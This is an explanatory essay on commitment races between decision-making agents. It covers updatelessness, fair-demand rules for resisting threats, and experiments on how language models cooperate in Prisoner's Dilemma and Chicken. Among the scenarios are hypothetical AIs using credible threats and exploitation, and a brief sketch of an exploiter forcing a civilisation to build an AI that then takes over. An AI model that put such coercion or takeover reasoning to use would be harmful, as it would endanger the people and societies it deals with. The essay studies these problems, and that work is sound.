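Under functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of its decision calculation wherever anyone runs that calculation. If Bob predicts Alice by running a copy of her reasoning, her choice determines both what she does and what he predicts. One might hope that two such agents would recognise that they are in the same race to commit first, and both stop.

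Alice and Bob would both swerve if they knew that they reasoned identically. Alice would compare both daring, which gets her −10, with both swerving, which gets her 0. In Chicken, even a small chance that they reason identically is enough. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob's decision mirrors hers with probability s, and that otherwise he will swerve. Daring is then worth (1 − s) × 1 + s × (−10) = 1 − 11s, and swerving is worth 0, so she should swerve if s is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

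By the same reasoning, she has much less reason to hold back in the demand game, where all she loses in a clash is the points she might have had. If Bob mirrors her claim with probability s and otherwise takes what she leaves, claiming 99 is worth 99(1 − s) on average and claiming 50 is worth 50. She should therefore claim 99 unless s is above 49/99, just under one half.

Functional decision theory doesn't give Alice a value for s. Soto points out that the theory needs a prior about how some calculations affect others, and that it uses the prior held at a single moment. If Alice's beliefs at that moment favour committing without further thought, she commits. DiGiovanni adds that two agents who share a decision theory as an ideal can still reason differently in practice, because they model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. So knowing that Bob accepts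 the same theory isn't enough to make s large.

### If few facts are harmful to learn

Soto mentions promising unpublished results by a researcher known as Diffractor. The results suggest that updateless policies are not that hard to compute and achieve good payoffs in the long run, provided that not too much information is harmful to learn. Soto calls such harmful information "information traps", by analogy with exploration traps in learning theory, which are actions an agent can't safely try even once because the damage is permanent.

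If information traps were rare, Alice could learn freely and accept an occasional loss. Suppose she loses 98 points in one encounter because she learns Bob's claim too soon, and nothing she learns in the next 999 hurts her. Her average loss is then about 0.1 points per encounter, and it keeps shrinking as long as she avoids further traps. She wouldn't need an especially good starting prior.

A guarantee about the long run is less useful if one early encounter matters more than all the rest. If Alice's first bargain decides who controls most of the available resources, she may never recover from a loss. It is also unclear how far the assumption holds in bargaining, where even thinking about the other side's incentives can reveal what they will demand. However, Soto thinks agents may find whole areas of thought that are usually safe to explore, and that very capable agents might notice this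 before getting caught in a race.

### Whether an updateless agent has to fear information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who invented a forerunner of functional decision theory, objected that Soto had misdescribed updatelessness. Yudkowsky held that an updateless agent does not need to stay ignorant, because it responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, unless a perverse opponent punishes it for having learned something. He argued that such an opponent would lose by doing so.

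He is right about an agent that has its prior and can work out the best policy from it. Such an agent can look and then ignore what it sees, so it can still achieve anything it could have achieved by not looking. Bob's bargaining program claims 99 if it predicts that Alice will work out its claim before fixing her own, but it would gain nothing by this if she claimed 60 anyway.

Soto agreed. He had described an agent scared of learning as an illustration, and he meant a trade-off between letting an action depend on information and not letting it. Alice can read the program's code, but she has to decide in advance whether her claim may depend on what she finds there. If she decides it may not, and the program turns out to claim 70 from everyone, her claim of 60 gets her nothing, when she could have had 30. On Yudkowsky's account, she should make this decision from her prior, but that can't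 ensure that her prior is accurate or compatible with Bob's.

Another reader argued that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updateful one, since it can adopt updateful behaviour wherever that is best. But as Soto had said earlier, an updateless agent does what looks best from its own prior, so the reader's claim holds only when judged by that prior. When Alice put the share of crazy predictors at 5 percent and it was really 30, she chose to dare and did worse than an updateful agent would have. She could have started with a richer prior, but Soto argues that any prior leaves out much of what she would need to commit confidently forever.

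### Updating on calculations but not on observations

One of Soto's readers proposed a compromise in which an agent lets the results of its calculations change how it ranks its policies but remains updateless about what it observes. This agent would pay in the ordinary coin bet and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. If the bet depended on a digit of pi that it had already computed, it would refuse to pay when the digit was even. The reader doubted that such situations are common. The agent gives up updatelessness about computations, which *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* calls "logical updatelessness".

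Demski had leaned the same way in 2019. He still thought it worthwhile to be updateless about observations, but being updateless about calculations no longer seemed to him to make sense. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently, though, because he suspected that there is no clear line between them.

Soto shares this suspicion and traces it to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued against a sharp distinction between truths that depend on meaning alone and truths that depend on experience. For example, if Alice runs Bob's program on her computer and reads the result from the screen, she has both performed a calculation and made an observation. Another reader defends the distinction between calculation and observation by pointing out that unlimited computing power would settle every question of calculation but would not reveal how a coin landed. Soto grants, for the sake of argument,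 that all the agents who matter would draw the line in the same place.

He was more worried that some agents would not adopt the compromise. If Alice adjusts to whatever she can calculate about Bob, Bob gains by committing early and making his commitment easy to calculate. For example, in a discussion under Demski's post, one reader defended a program that plays Chicken by swerving unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another reader asked what a human should do against this program if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate the human's decision. The second reader would not swerve, expecting the program to predict this and swerve, and the program's defender agreed that it would. The program's extra computing power lets it predict the human's decision, which leads it to yield.

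The compromise would remove one cause of commitment races, because agents that adopted it would have no reason to cut their thinking short. But if everyone else adopted it, Bob could profit by not doing so. Soto said he would adopt it if he were very sure that all other agents did too and that they could reliably deter exploitation. He considered this conceivable but not very likely.

The reader who made the proposal was willing to lose some value in such cases, and suggested that the agent could sometimes protect itself with a separate commitment, such as building another agent to act for it. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose this commitment before thinking much about anything, so it might choose a bad one.

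### Whether there has to be a race

Another reader doubted that updateless agents can race at all, because an agent calculating its decision is only discovering what the decision was always going to be, so neither agent decides first. Soto agreed that there is already a mathematical fact about what each agent will do, but replied that the agents don't know this fact while they are thinking, and what they believe in the meantime affects how they think. If Alice believes that Bob is probably simulating her and will take whatever she leaves, her calculation may end early with a claim of 99. If Bob's calculation ends in the same way, both get nothing, even though neither decided first.

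Soto added that there is no race if each agent believes the other's action is completely independent of its own, because neither expects to gain by committing early. They can still crash, as the two drivers did when each was 95 percent sure the other would swerve.

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* accepted that agents gain by committing before they read each other's commitments, but denied that this forces them to hurry. Alice can put off reading Bob's commitment until she has finished thinking about her own. Her only other deadline comes when she has used so much computing power that nobody else has enough to simulate her. The post dismisses agents that commit at once without thinking, arguing that either they are too stupid to have any power or cleverer agents created them, in which case one can bargain with the creators instead.

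Within days, the post's author added two doubts. The first was that Alice might be unable to think clearly about her own commitment without imagining Bob accurately enough to be influenced by him. The second, which the author called potentially fatal, concerns an exception Alice would want to make. Suppose she has committed to claiming 50, and Bob has bound himself to claim 70 without considering how she might respond. If she makes an exception for agents like him, she gets 30 instead of nothing. The exception excludes anyone who committed because they foresaw it, so it shouldn't encourage anyone to commit. But if other agents make the same exception, those who bind themselves without thinking get the larger share, and agents again do better by not thinking.

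Before the author raised this second doubt, a reader had argued that refusing such demands discourages them, because it punishes the earlier decision to become so stubborn. At first the author could not believe that refusing would discourage agents too simple to simulate Alice, but then allowed that even they might share some of her simpler reasoning and so be influenced by it. The author ended up less certain that commitment races resolve fairly.

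Another of Soto's readers blamed game theory instead of updatelessness. This reader argued that people want something from decision theory that it can deliver only for a single player, and that games with several players can't be reduced to that case. Soto largely agreed, and called the problem a fundamental obstacle in interactions between agents. The reader was right not to blame updatelessness, because updateful agents who choose simultaneously can crash too. But accepting the objection means giving up the hope that updatelessness would make the timing of commitments harmless.

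### Whether a good solution exists even in theory

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, had thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. In an exchange with Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, Dai was unsure that the problem has a good solution even in theory. Others who had worked on it seemed stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had described how he would respond to an unfair demand in one particular game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even informally. Dai thought it plausible that the best anyone can do is try to win these races by being as clever as possible, or mix racing with trade and cooperation.

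Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve. He had only meant to describe some properties that a solution would need. Kokotajlo suggested that perhaps no simple algorithm copes well with many different agents who learn about one another and make commitments over a long period, and that many humans might do better in such a world than any simple algorithm. He still hoped that a good one exists.

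*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists commitment races among several unsolved problems. The races extend into logical time, and it is unclear how to make the most obvious remedy, logical updatelessness, work. Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track.

Another puzzle on Dai's list shows how much an agent's success depends on the other agents in the population. Most members of a population cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma because they expect others to reason as they do. A few always defect, and nobody can tell the two types apart. Suppose two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If nine players in ten cooperate and pairs form at random, a cooperator averages 2.7 points and a defector 4.6.

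Soto claims only that no method of deciding what to update on works for all priors, which doesn't prove that updateless agents will usually end up in conflict. He thinks the problem may be solvable for particular priors, including those that real agents are likely to have, and he considers it very probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe. He allows that practical measures might reduce the problem to almost nothing, though he isn't sure he is that optimistic. But he rejects the assumption that agents will be safe simply because they are updateless.

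Disaster is likely only if agents with dangerous combinations of priors often meet. In Chicken, the drivers crash only if both are confident that the other will adjust. If drivers meet at random, one encounter in a hundred ends in a crash when a tenth of drivers are that confident, and one in four when half are. DiGiovanni's and Soto's arguments don't establish which figure is closer to the truth, because that depends on what the drivers had learned about one another before they froze their priors.

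## Fair-demand rules and whether agents would converge on them

Commitment races start because an agent can gain by making a demand early. If Alice could respond to demands so that her opponents didn't benefit from excessive ones, they would have no reason to hurry, and it would matter much less when anyone froze their prior. Yudkowsky has described a rule for doing this.

### Refusing just often enough

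Bob and Alice have $10 to divide. Bob demands $6 and has bound himself to leave both of them with nothing if he doesn't get it. Alice thinks $5 each would be fair. If she always gives in to such demands, Bob gains a dollar by making this one. If she always refuses, she loses the $4 he would have left her. In her place, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Bob then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5.

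In general, let F be what Alice considers Bob's fair share and d what he demands. She accepts any demand up to F. If d is larger, she accepts with a probability p(d) just low enough that

p(d) × d < F, or equivalently p(d) < F/d.

The table shows the averages when F is $5, ignoring the sliver by which she goes below F/d.

| Bob demands | Alice accepts | Bob's average | Alice's average | Average waste |
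|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% of the time | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% of the time | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The formula doesn't depend on when Bob committed, so, as Yudkowsky points out, Bob can't get around it by committing before Alice does. Alice refuses only as often as needed to keep Bob from gaining by his demand, and she doesn't look for ways to hurt him.

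The rule still works, with some loss, when the two disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks a fair split is $6 for themselves and $4 for the other. Bob demands $6, and Alice accepts with a probability just under 4/6, or two thirds. On average he gets just under $4 and she gets about $2.67, so they lose about a third of the money. Bob could have had $4 for certain by asking for it, but backing down whenever Alice had a self-serving idea of fairness would reward her for having one.

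Alice and Bob lose less when their disagreement is smaller. Alice accepts 96 percent of the time if each thinks they are due $5.10, but only one time in nine if each thinks they are due $9. In the earlier dispute over 100 acres, where Alice held the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard and Bob the Nash standard, Bob would accept her claim to two thirds of the land three times out of four instead of always fighting over it.

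One of Soto's readers suggested a similar rule for Chicken: if Alice finds that Bob has committed to daring, she should dare often enough to make him regret it. If the fair outcome is that both swerve and get 0, his daring must earn him less than 0 on average. When she dares with probability p, his average payoff is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p, which is negative if p is above 1/11. If Bob adapts to this rule, he will swerve, and so will she. If he dares regardless and p is just above 1/11, she swerves about ten times in eleven and crashes otherwise, for an average payoff of about −1.82.

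| Chance that Bob dares regardless | Alice always dares | Alice dares 1 time in 11 if he dares | Alice yields if he dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5% | +0.45 | −0.09 | −1 |
| 30% | −2.3 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −0.91 | −1 |
| 70% | −6.7 | −1.27 | −1 |

Of these three policies, the rule is best when the chance is between about 11 and 55 percent. Below 11 percent, Alice does better by always daring, so bullying beats the rule in a population that gives way to bullies. If the other drivers also follow the rule, bullying them is no longer worthwhile, because a driver who always dares against them gets slightly less than 0.

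### Ignoring threats altogether

Parfit considered a blunter defence against his threat-fulfiller, which is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to a threat, whatever the consequences. On the desert island, the man forced to work for the bomb's owner could turn himself into a threat-ignorer. The owner can see the change and gains nothing by blowing them both up, so he stops making threats and the man is free.

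Then the owner briefly forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to set off the bomb unless the man hands over a coconut he has just picked. The man refuses, the owner sets off the bomb, and both die. Parfit held that it had been rational to become a threat-ignorer, because the risk was small and the servitude was wretched, but that the refusal itself was irrational. An updateless agent would consider the refusal rational too, for the same reason that it pays $100 on heads.

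Yudkowsky's approach would very probably have saved both men. If a threatener gains g when the victim gives in and loses L when he has to carry out the threat, the victim can deter him by refusing with a probability just above g/(g + L). For Chicken that is 1/11. If the owner values his life a million times as much as a coconut, it is about one in a million, so a threat made out of forgetfulness would almost never lead to an explosion. A demand for years of labour would call for more frequent refusals. The deterrent works only if the owner knows the probability and does the arithmetic, which makes it harder to understand than a policy of never giving in.

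### Retreating in steps

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni discusses another of Yudkowsky's proposals, which replaces the gamble with a series of successively worse offers. Alice starts with the outcome she considers fair. If Bob rejects it, she offers one that is worse for her and slightly worse for him. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with Alice's payoff first. Bob works down his own list, and they settle where the lists meet. If the offers become too lopsided, Yudkowsky would stop and accept no agreement.

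Here is how this might work when two parties divide 100 points. In the middle column, each party gives up two points for every point it takes from the other, as in Yudkowsky's example. In the right-hand column, each gives up ten.

| What each thinks is their own fair share | Result at two to one | Result at ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| Alice 50, Bob 50 | 50 each | 50 each |
| Alice 60, Bob 50 | Alice 40, Bob 30 | Alice 48.9, Bob 38.9 |
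| Alice 60, Bob 60 | 20 each | 37.8 each |

If Alice decides that she deserves 60 and Bob believes in an even split, she ends up with 40 under the two-to-one steps or 48.9 under the ten-to-one steps, instead of 50. A greedy agent loses more when the steps are steeper, but so do two parties who sincerely disagree. If both think they deserve 60, the two-to-one steps destroy 60 points for certain, while probabilistic refusal would have lost a third of the points on average. The ten-to-one steps destroy only about 24, but an agent then loses little by inflating its idea of fairness.

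DiGiovanni grants that the procedure avoids all-out conflict without rewarding larger demands, provided both sides agree to use it, but one side may prefer not to. DiGiovanni imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, facing one called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down rather than fight, and it doesn't mind fighting very much. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would know that the worst outcome had been ruled out and could risk demanding more, so Clippy opts out.

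Suppose that without the procedure, Clippy would demand 90 points and expect Friendly to yield 80 percent of the time, for an average of 72 points. With the procedure, Clippy would get 20 points even in a clash. If Friendly still yielded 80 percent of the time, Clippy would average 76 points and would gladly take part. But if Friendly yielded only half the time because a clash was now less bad for it, Clippy would average 55 points, less than it would expect without the procedure.

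Friendly could promise not to demand more than it would have without the procedure. DiGiovanni thinks this promise would be harder to verify than most, because Clippy would need to know what Friendly would have done in a situation that never arose, given whatever else might have influenced Friendly by then.

### A solution its author withdrew

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* arrived at much the same arithmetic as the two-to-one steps. Two agents commit to shares of a pie without looking at each other's commitments. If each claims 49 percent, the claims are compatible and backup commitments divide most of what is left. If each claims 51 percent, each agent destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus a further half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each round of destruction sets off a smaller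 one, and the shares settle at 47 percent, since 49 − ½ × (51 − 47) = 47. Two claims of 60 percent would leave each agent with 20 percent. The waste is always three times the amount by which the two claims together exceed the whole pie.

The second punishment is meant to deter overclaiming. If Alice only cut Bob back to 49 percent, he could claim 70 at no risk. At worst he would get 49, and he would get the full 70 if she turned out to have claimed only 30.

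The post's author expected superintelligent agents to understand each other's biases well enough that their claims would nearly match. After the first of the two doubts described earlier, on 13 April, the author still gave the solution a 75 percent chance of working. The second doubt, on 16 April, concerned opponents who bind themselves without considering how anyone will respond. After that, the author claimed only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the rule keeps this from turning into a disaster.

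### Opponents who don't adapt

Yudkowsky's rule has the same difficulty. The rule makes $6 a poor demand for Bob if he considers Alice's response before he commits, but DiGiovanni asks why she should be confident that he will. She chose her rule in advance so that he couldn't push her around by committing, and he may have chosen his demand in advance for the same reason. He may have reasoned that many people comply with a demand once they see that it is unconditional.

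In the $10 game, this is a weak reason for Alice to give up the rule. Against a Bob who has irrevocably demanded $6, she gets $3.33 on average by following the rule, instead of the $4 she would get by yielding. But if she were known to yield to everyone, a Bob who adapts would demand $9 and leave her $1, instead of the $5 she would get under the rule. The rule is better for her unless more than about 86 percent of the people she meets are committed to $6 whatever she does.

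Alice risks much more by following the rule when conflict hurts her more than it hurts her opponent. Suppose she loses 100 points in a crash and Bob loses only 10. She still has to dare one time in eleven to deter him, but if he dares regardless, she now averages −10, whereas yielding would get her −1. The rule is therefore worth following only if fewer than one opponent in ten dares regardless. An AI like Clippy, which loses little from a fight, is thus a hard case for both the rule and the stepwise retreat.

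Kokotajlo proposed giving an agent an almost absolute constraint against letting others exploit it. A critic replied that the same reasoning might lead potential exploiters to adopt an equally firm constraint against being fair. Kokotajlo answered that exploitation by definition benefits the exploiter, so nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in to threats, though others might still do terrible things to it. He accepted that if enough opponents were already committed to doing such things, the protection might not be worth having.

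Yudkowsky believes that commitment races occur only between agents who will "in some sense, act like idiots" when they face someone who seems committed. His critic argued that an opponent who carries out a pointless threat may be following through on a commitment that looked good when it was made. Two drivers who each committed because they were 95 percent sure the other would yield are an example.

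Soto raised a different problem in reply to the reader who had suggested daring sometimes in Chicken. The reader argued that even when Alice has learned that Bob will dare, she might exist only in Bob's imagination, as he works out how she would respond. Her willingness to crash could then keep him from committing. Soto asked why Alice's insistence on her own notion of fairness should persuade Bob to adopt it. Bob might instead make an "even more meta" move and punish any notion of fairness too far from his own.

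For example, Bob might announce that unless Alice accepts his demand for $6 outright, he will destroy half of whatever she receives. Following the rule would then get her $1.67 on average, while giving in would get her $4 but let his threat succeed. If she follows the rule anyway, the threat gains him nothing but costs her another $1.67. She could prepare a punishment for people who punish her notion of fairness, and he could prepare one for that. Soto answers that all of this depends on the agents' priors.

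Yudkowsky distrusts the idea that somebody has to win such contests of sophistication. He invented timeless decision theory, the forerunner of functional decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew all about each other would be stuck betraying each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends being equally suspicious of stories in which whoever makes some move logically first gets $9 and the other gets $1, especially if the winner is the agent with less computing power, but he told Dai that he didn't know how to resolve the problem in bargaining.

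### The case for convergence

If Alice can't count on her opponents to adapt, her rule prevents conflict only when they follow a compatible rule. DiGiovanni concludes that fair-demand rules would solve the whole problem only if virtually every agent that could enter a high-stakes negotiation adopted them.

There are reasons to hope that agents would converge on the same fair-demand rule. Capable agents often arrive at the same methods because those methods work best, and Yudkowsky expects the sane version of his reasoning to carry over to every case. Agents who reason alike may also realise that their choices are correlated, so an agent who decides to be greedy should expect the other to be greedy too. In Chicken, as calculated earlier, even a small chance of this can be enough to make Alice swerve.

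Agents with fair habits may also be more common to begin with. DiGiovanni notes that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetric ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo adds that people have long lived with binding commitments. In some cultures, anyone could swear an oath, and people who broke one lost a great deal of status. Over time, societies developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests deal with one another without encouraging exploiters. An AI could study how well each of those ideas worked, including between people from different cultures.

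Kokotajlo also thinks the incentives may reverse. Threats benefit an agent when most of those it meets choose whatever is best for them given the threat. If many of them resist exploitation on principle, an aggressive agent wastes its resources on fights and may provoke the others into uniting against it. An agent that always gives in to credible threats has reason to change once it understands commitment races, and most agents, human or artificial, won't start out that way.

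Kokotajlo named the problem and still treats it as one of his highest priorities, but he is optimistic overall. He expects advanced AIs to form a society that cooperates at least as well as dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional civilisation of exceptionally good cooperators. Even if AIs were only as competent as people, he thinks the most likely outcome by far is that they would talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually set up a stable government.

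### The case against

Agents may make their most important commitments before they have finished learning. Kokotajlo worries that an AI might pick up a crude account of rationality while it is still "young" and "dumb". If its designers asked today's experts what rationality is, they would hear about theories on which an agent should choose its best response to everyone else. Such theories also work well in many ordinary situations, so the AI might keep using one until it was already in a commitment race.

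Agents that could reason alike may have an incentive not to. DiGiovanni told a reader that an agent gains by making its decision independent of its opponent's, if it can do so and is confident enough that the opponent will concede. The reader had suggested that Alice could avoid excessive demands just by reading Bob's code, or by knowing from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair demands. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter. But if Alice reads Bob's code and adapts to his refusals, Bob can exploit this by committing to a high demand. And if some agents have already committed to high demands, insisting on fairness with all of them is dangerous.

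DiGiovanni pointed out that agents with different histories may also have learned different bargaining methods. Learning from people might not help much. Another participant in Kokotajlo's discussion thought humans were "kind of terrible" at resisting threats. People obey threats of damnation that nobody can back up, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learned from people or deferred to them could be equally bad, and it might face threats unlike any in human history.

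Kokotajlo replied that society functions even though most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved. Kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it, and governments' own demands, such as taxes, are much milder. The other participant answered that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content. An exploiter that threatened a whole civilisation could order it to build an AI that served the exploiter, and then let that AI take over. Kokotajlo shared some of this concern. He said that much of the risk he sees of truly nasty conflict comes from AIs that defer to humans on these questions.

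According to Soto, more intelligence may not make the problem easier. A newly built AI that knew only as much game theory as people do now would see that a few commitments were clearly good and a few clearly bad, and would be unsure about the rest. A superintelligence would understand far more, but the value of its commitments would depend on how other, equally complex superintelligences thought and reacted, so the game would get harder as the players became more skilled.

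Competition might still eliminate the agents that commit recklessly. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. Suppose a bet wins 60 percent of the time and doubles the stake when it wins. A gambler who stakes everything each time has the highest expected wealth after ten bets, about 6.2 times the starting sum, but also a 99.4 percent chance of being broke by then. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule stakes the fraction of current wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which here is 20 percent. After six wins and four losses, this gambler has about 22 percent more than at the start.

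An updateless agent that always dares bets heavily on its prior. When 5 percent of opponents dare regardless, it averages 0.45 per encounter, while an agent known to yield averages −1. But if a crash were fatal, only about 36 percent of agents that always dare would survive 20 encounters. An updateful agent can always respond to what it sees, so it avoids crashes and may last longer. Soto points out, however, that others may exploit an updateful agent until it has lost most of its resources. He doesn't know which effect would be stronger in the training of a single AI, in dealings between agents on Earth, or between galaxies. Which decision theory a superintelligence ends up with might depend on accidents of its history.

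Soto considers several hopes about superintelligences, including that most of them will converge on the same neatly specified degree of updatelessness and that this degree will be high. He also considers whether they could all step behind roughly the same veil of ignorance to trade with agents they can't contact, and whether those that do meet could easily reach a Pareto-optimal outcome without falling into commitment races. He says these things certainly don't look "very likely" (above 80 percent), and he thinks they are unlikely (below 50 percent). He doesn't give a separate figure for each, so he may think some are much less likely than that.

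### How language models choose

Existing AI systems offer some evidence about whether agents with different histories reason alike. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied how well isolated language models can predict one another when their interests partly conflict. In these settings, agents influence each other without communicating or otherwise acting on each other. MATS, the AI safety training programme where Chan did the work, treats such predictive skills as indicators of both opportunities and risks in its summary (MATS, 2025).

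Chan also discusses models that cooperate because they expect others to reason as they do. This helps a model that faces an identical copy of itself. A model that faces a different one may need considerable skill at prediction to tell whether the other will cooperate, and without that skill it may let the other exploit it. Chan mentions some evidence that GPT-5 has this weakness.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments, reported in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, on how much similarity to the other player affects models' choices. They told nine language models to maximise their own points, gave them a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similarly the other player reasoned, and collected ten answers for each decision. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the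 cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players are set to defect and one considers cooperating. If the other would follow with probability s, switching yields 2s points on average and defecting yields 1, so switching is better when s is above one half.

Six of the nine models behaved roughly this way. They always defected when the score was 0 percent, and always cooperated once it reached some point between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never at higher ones. In some of their written reasoning, these two models accepted that the other player would think exactly as they did, and inferred that both would defect. So two agents who know that they reason identically may still not both cooperate, because that depends on what they think their similarity implies.

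Kundu and colleagues tested five models on Chicken, using the payoffs from the table for Alice and Bob. With no information about similarity, the models mostly chose to swerve 90 percent of the time, as in the stable outcome for two blindfolded drivers. Given a similarity score above zero, most swerved every time. The lowest such score was 10 percent, so this fits the earlier calculation that a 1 in 11 chance of mirrored decisions is enough. At a score of 0 percent, Gemma 4 never swerved and Gemini 3 Flash swerved 70 percent of the time. One argument for daring was that a player completely unlike oneself wouldn't make the same choice.

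These results are encouraging for correlated choices, but the models tended to trust the similarity score even when it was meaningless. When Kundu and colleagues said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised it as noise. Even these two cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the meaningless score was 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also sensitive to wording, and always defected when the prompt described the same score as a difference instead of a similarity.

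The models also overestimated how alike they were. Their answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, differed so much that similarity scores based on actual agreement led to almost no cooperation, and the models averaged 1.02 points. When they instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they averaged 1.62. Overestimating similarity raised their average here because both sides did it. A model that cooperated because of this mistake would have got nothing against an opponent that judged the similarity correctly.

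None of these experiments let a model commit before its opponent, so they test the correlation of choices more directly than commitment races. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models have grown alike in competitive rationality, but how they cooperate differs between providers and model generations. Its tests included bargaining games against opponents with fixed strategies.

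*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as readily with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy of themselves, so their cooperation depended on the expected match rather than on shared identity. But identical instructions to be "rational" pushed different families of models in opposite directions. Sampling a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios was enough to predict about half of the variation in its later choices. An opponent that can be predicted from so few samples is easier to adapt to and to exploit.

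*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on games against a copy of itself made the model Kimi more favourable to causal decision theory, under which an agent ignores any correlation between its choice and the other player's unless one causes the other. A likely reason is that defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so training that rewards each move separately favours defection. DiGiovanni had cited earlier evidence that some reinforcement learning methods select for this behaviour. Kundu and colleagues point to the opposite tendency in Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, where more capable models were more sympathetic to evidential decision theory, which takes such correlations into account.

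## Delays, conditional commitments and fallback agreements

Fair-demand rules prevent conflict only where nearly everyone follows compatible ones, and Alice can't count on that. Several proposals are designed for situations where agents sometimes commit early and some of their commitments clash. They are meant to help agents know more when they commit, or lose less when their commitments clash.

### Studying bargaining without studying Bob

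Waiting hurt Alice because she might work out Bob's claim before fixing her own. Kokotajlo suggests that an agent could make one cautious change to itself early on, so that it keeps learning about the world and about bargaining in general but puts off thinking about what hostile agents are likely to commit to. It would lift this restriction once it had found and adopted a way of bargaining with good properties. Kokotajlo thinks things may mostly work out if agents are smart enough to do this before they stumble on too much information about one another.

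This would work against Bob's bargaining program, which claims 99 only if it predicts that Alice will work out its claim before fixing hers. She can study bargaining theory for as long as she likes, fix a claim of 60, and only then read the program's code. By then she may have heard of the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard, so she is less likely to start a war out of ignorance.

The plan assumes that Alice can tell which thoughts are about her opponents. Much of the general knowledge about bargaining is about what bargainers do, and if she reads that everyone in Bob's trade claims 70, she has learned his claim without thinking about him. Facts about whole populations can be risky too. Suppose some people claim 70 whatever the other side does, and everyone else checks how common this is and asks for only 30 once more than two people in five do it. At that point the stubborn claimers average 70 ×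 0.6 = 42 points and those who checked get 30, so stubborn claiming spreads.

Bob may also not give Alice the time she needs. One reader of Kokotajlo's post imagined two programs haggling over a used car, where one announces that it will call off the deal if the other thinks for more than ten steps. The slower program can then use only the choices it worked out beforehand. Similarly, an opponent who simulates Alice for 100 steps never sees her correct a mistake on step 101. Alice also has to adopt the restriction itself early, relying on her judgement at that point of which subjects are safe.

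### Fixing a method and leaving the facts for later

Another reader proposed separating learning about the world from choosing how to divide it, both of which Alice is tempted to rush. She could commit now to a procedure to follow when she meets a bargaining partner. The two of them would agree on a model of the world, using what they know by then, and apply a fixed rule to it, such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

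In the earlier dispute over 100 acres, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave Alice two thirds of the land because Bob could use only 50 acres. If he could use all 100, she would get half. Under the proposal, they commit to the rule today and wait until they meet to check how much land Bob can use, so they lose nothing by continuing to learn about farming.

The reader who proposed this conceded that choosing the rule is still a bargaining problem. If Bob can use only 50 acres, Alice gets more from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than from the Nash solution. She therefore gains by committing to it before Bob commits to the Nash solution, so they now race to commit to a rule instead of a division of the land. They can also compete over the procedure for agreeing on facts. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, about 17 acres depend on how much land they agree Bob can use, so each prefers a procedure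 likely to favour their own answer. A participant in a related discussion made the same point about priors. If everyone could share any of five priors, and each is slightly better for somebody, one agent may announce very early that it will only use the third.

Kokotajlo thought the commitment might be reasonable, but he had been "burned" by others that seemed good and turned out to be dangerous, so he wanted stronger grounds for thinking it safe. He also asked what would happen with cooperative agents who don't want to agree on a model of the world. The proposer suggested an escape clause under which Alice keeps to the procedure unless her counterpart offers reasons that convince a part of her mind set aside for weighing arguments. Kokotajlo liked this, provided that this part reasons about universal principles and natural meeting points. If it instead reasoned about what would lead to the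 best results given her current beliefs, a credible threat would count as a good reason.

Other readers wanted to attach exceptions to a commitment, such as "unless I meet an agent with commitment X". Kokotajlo answered that the problem then becomes which exceptions to include. Alice may need a very long time to think of the right ones. Meanwhile, she may realise that a certain kind of agent will threaten her whatever she does, and make an exception for it, which is how late agents lose.

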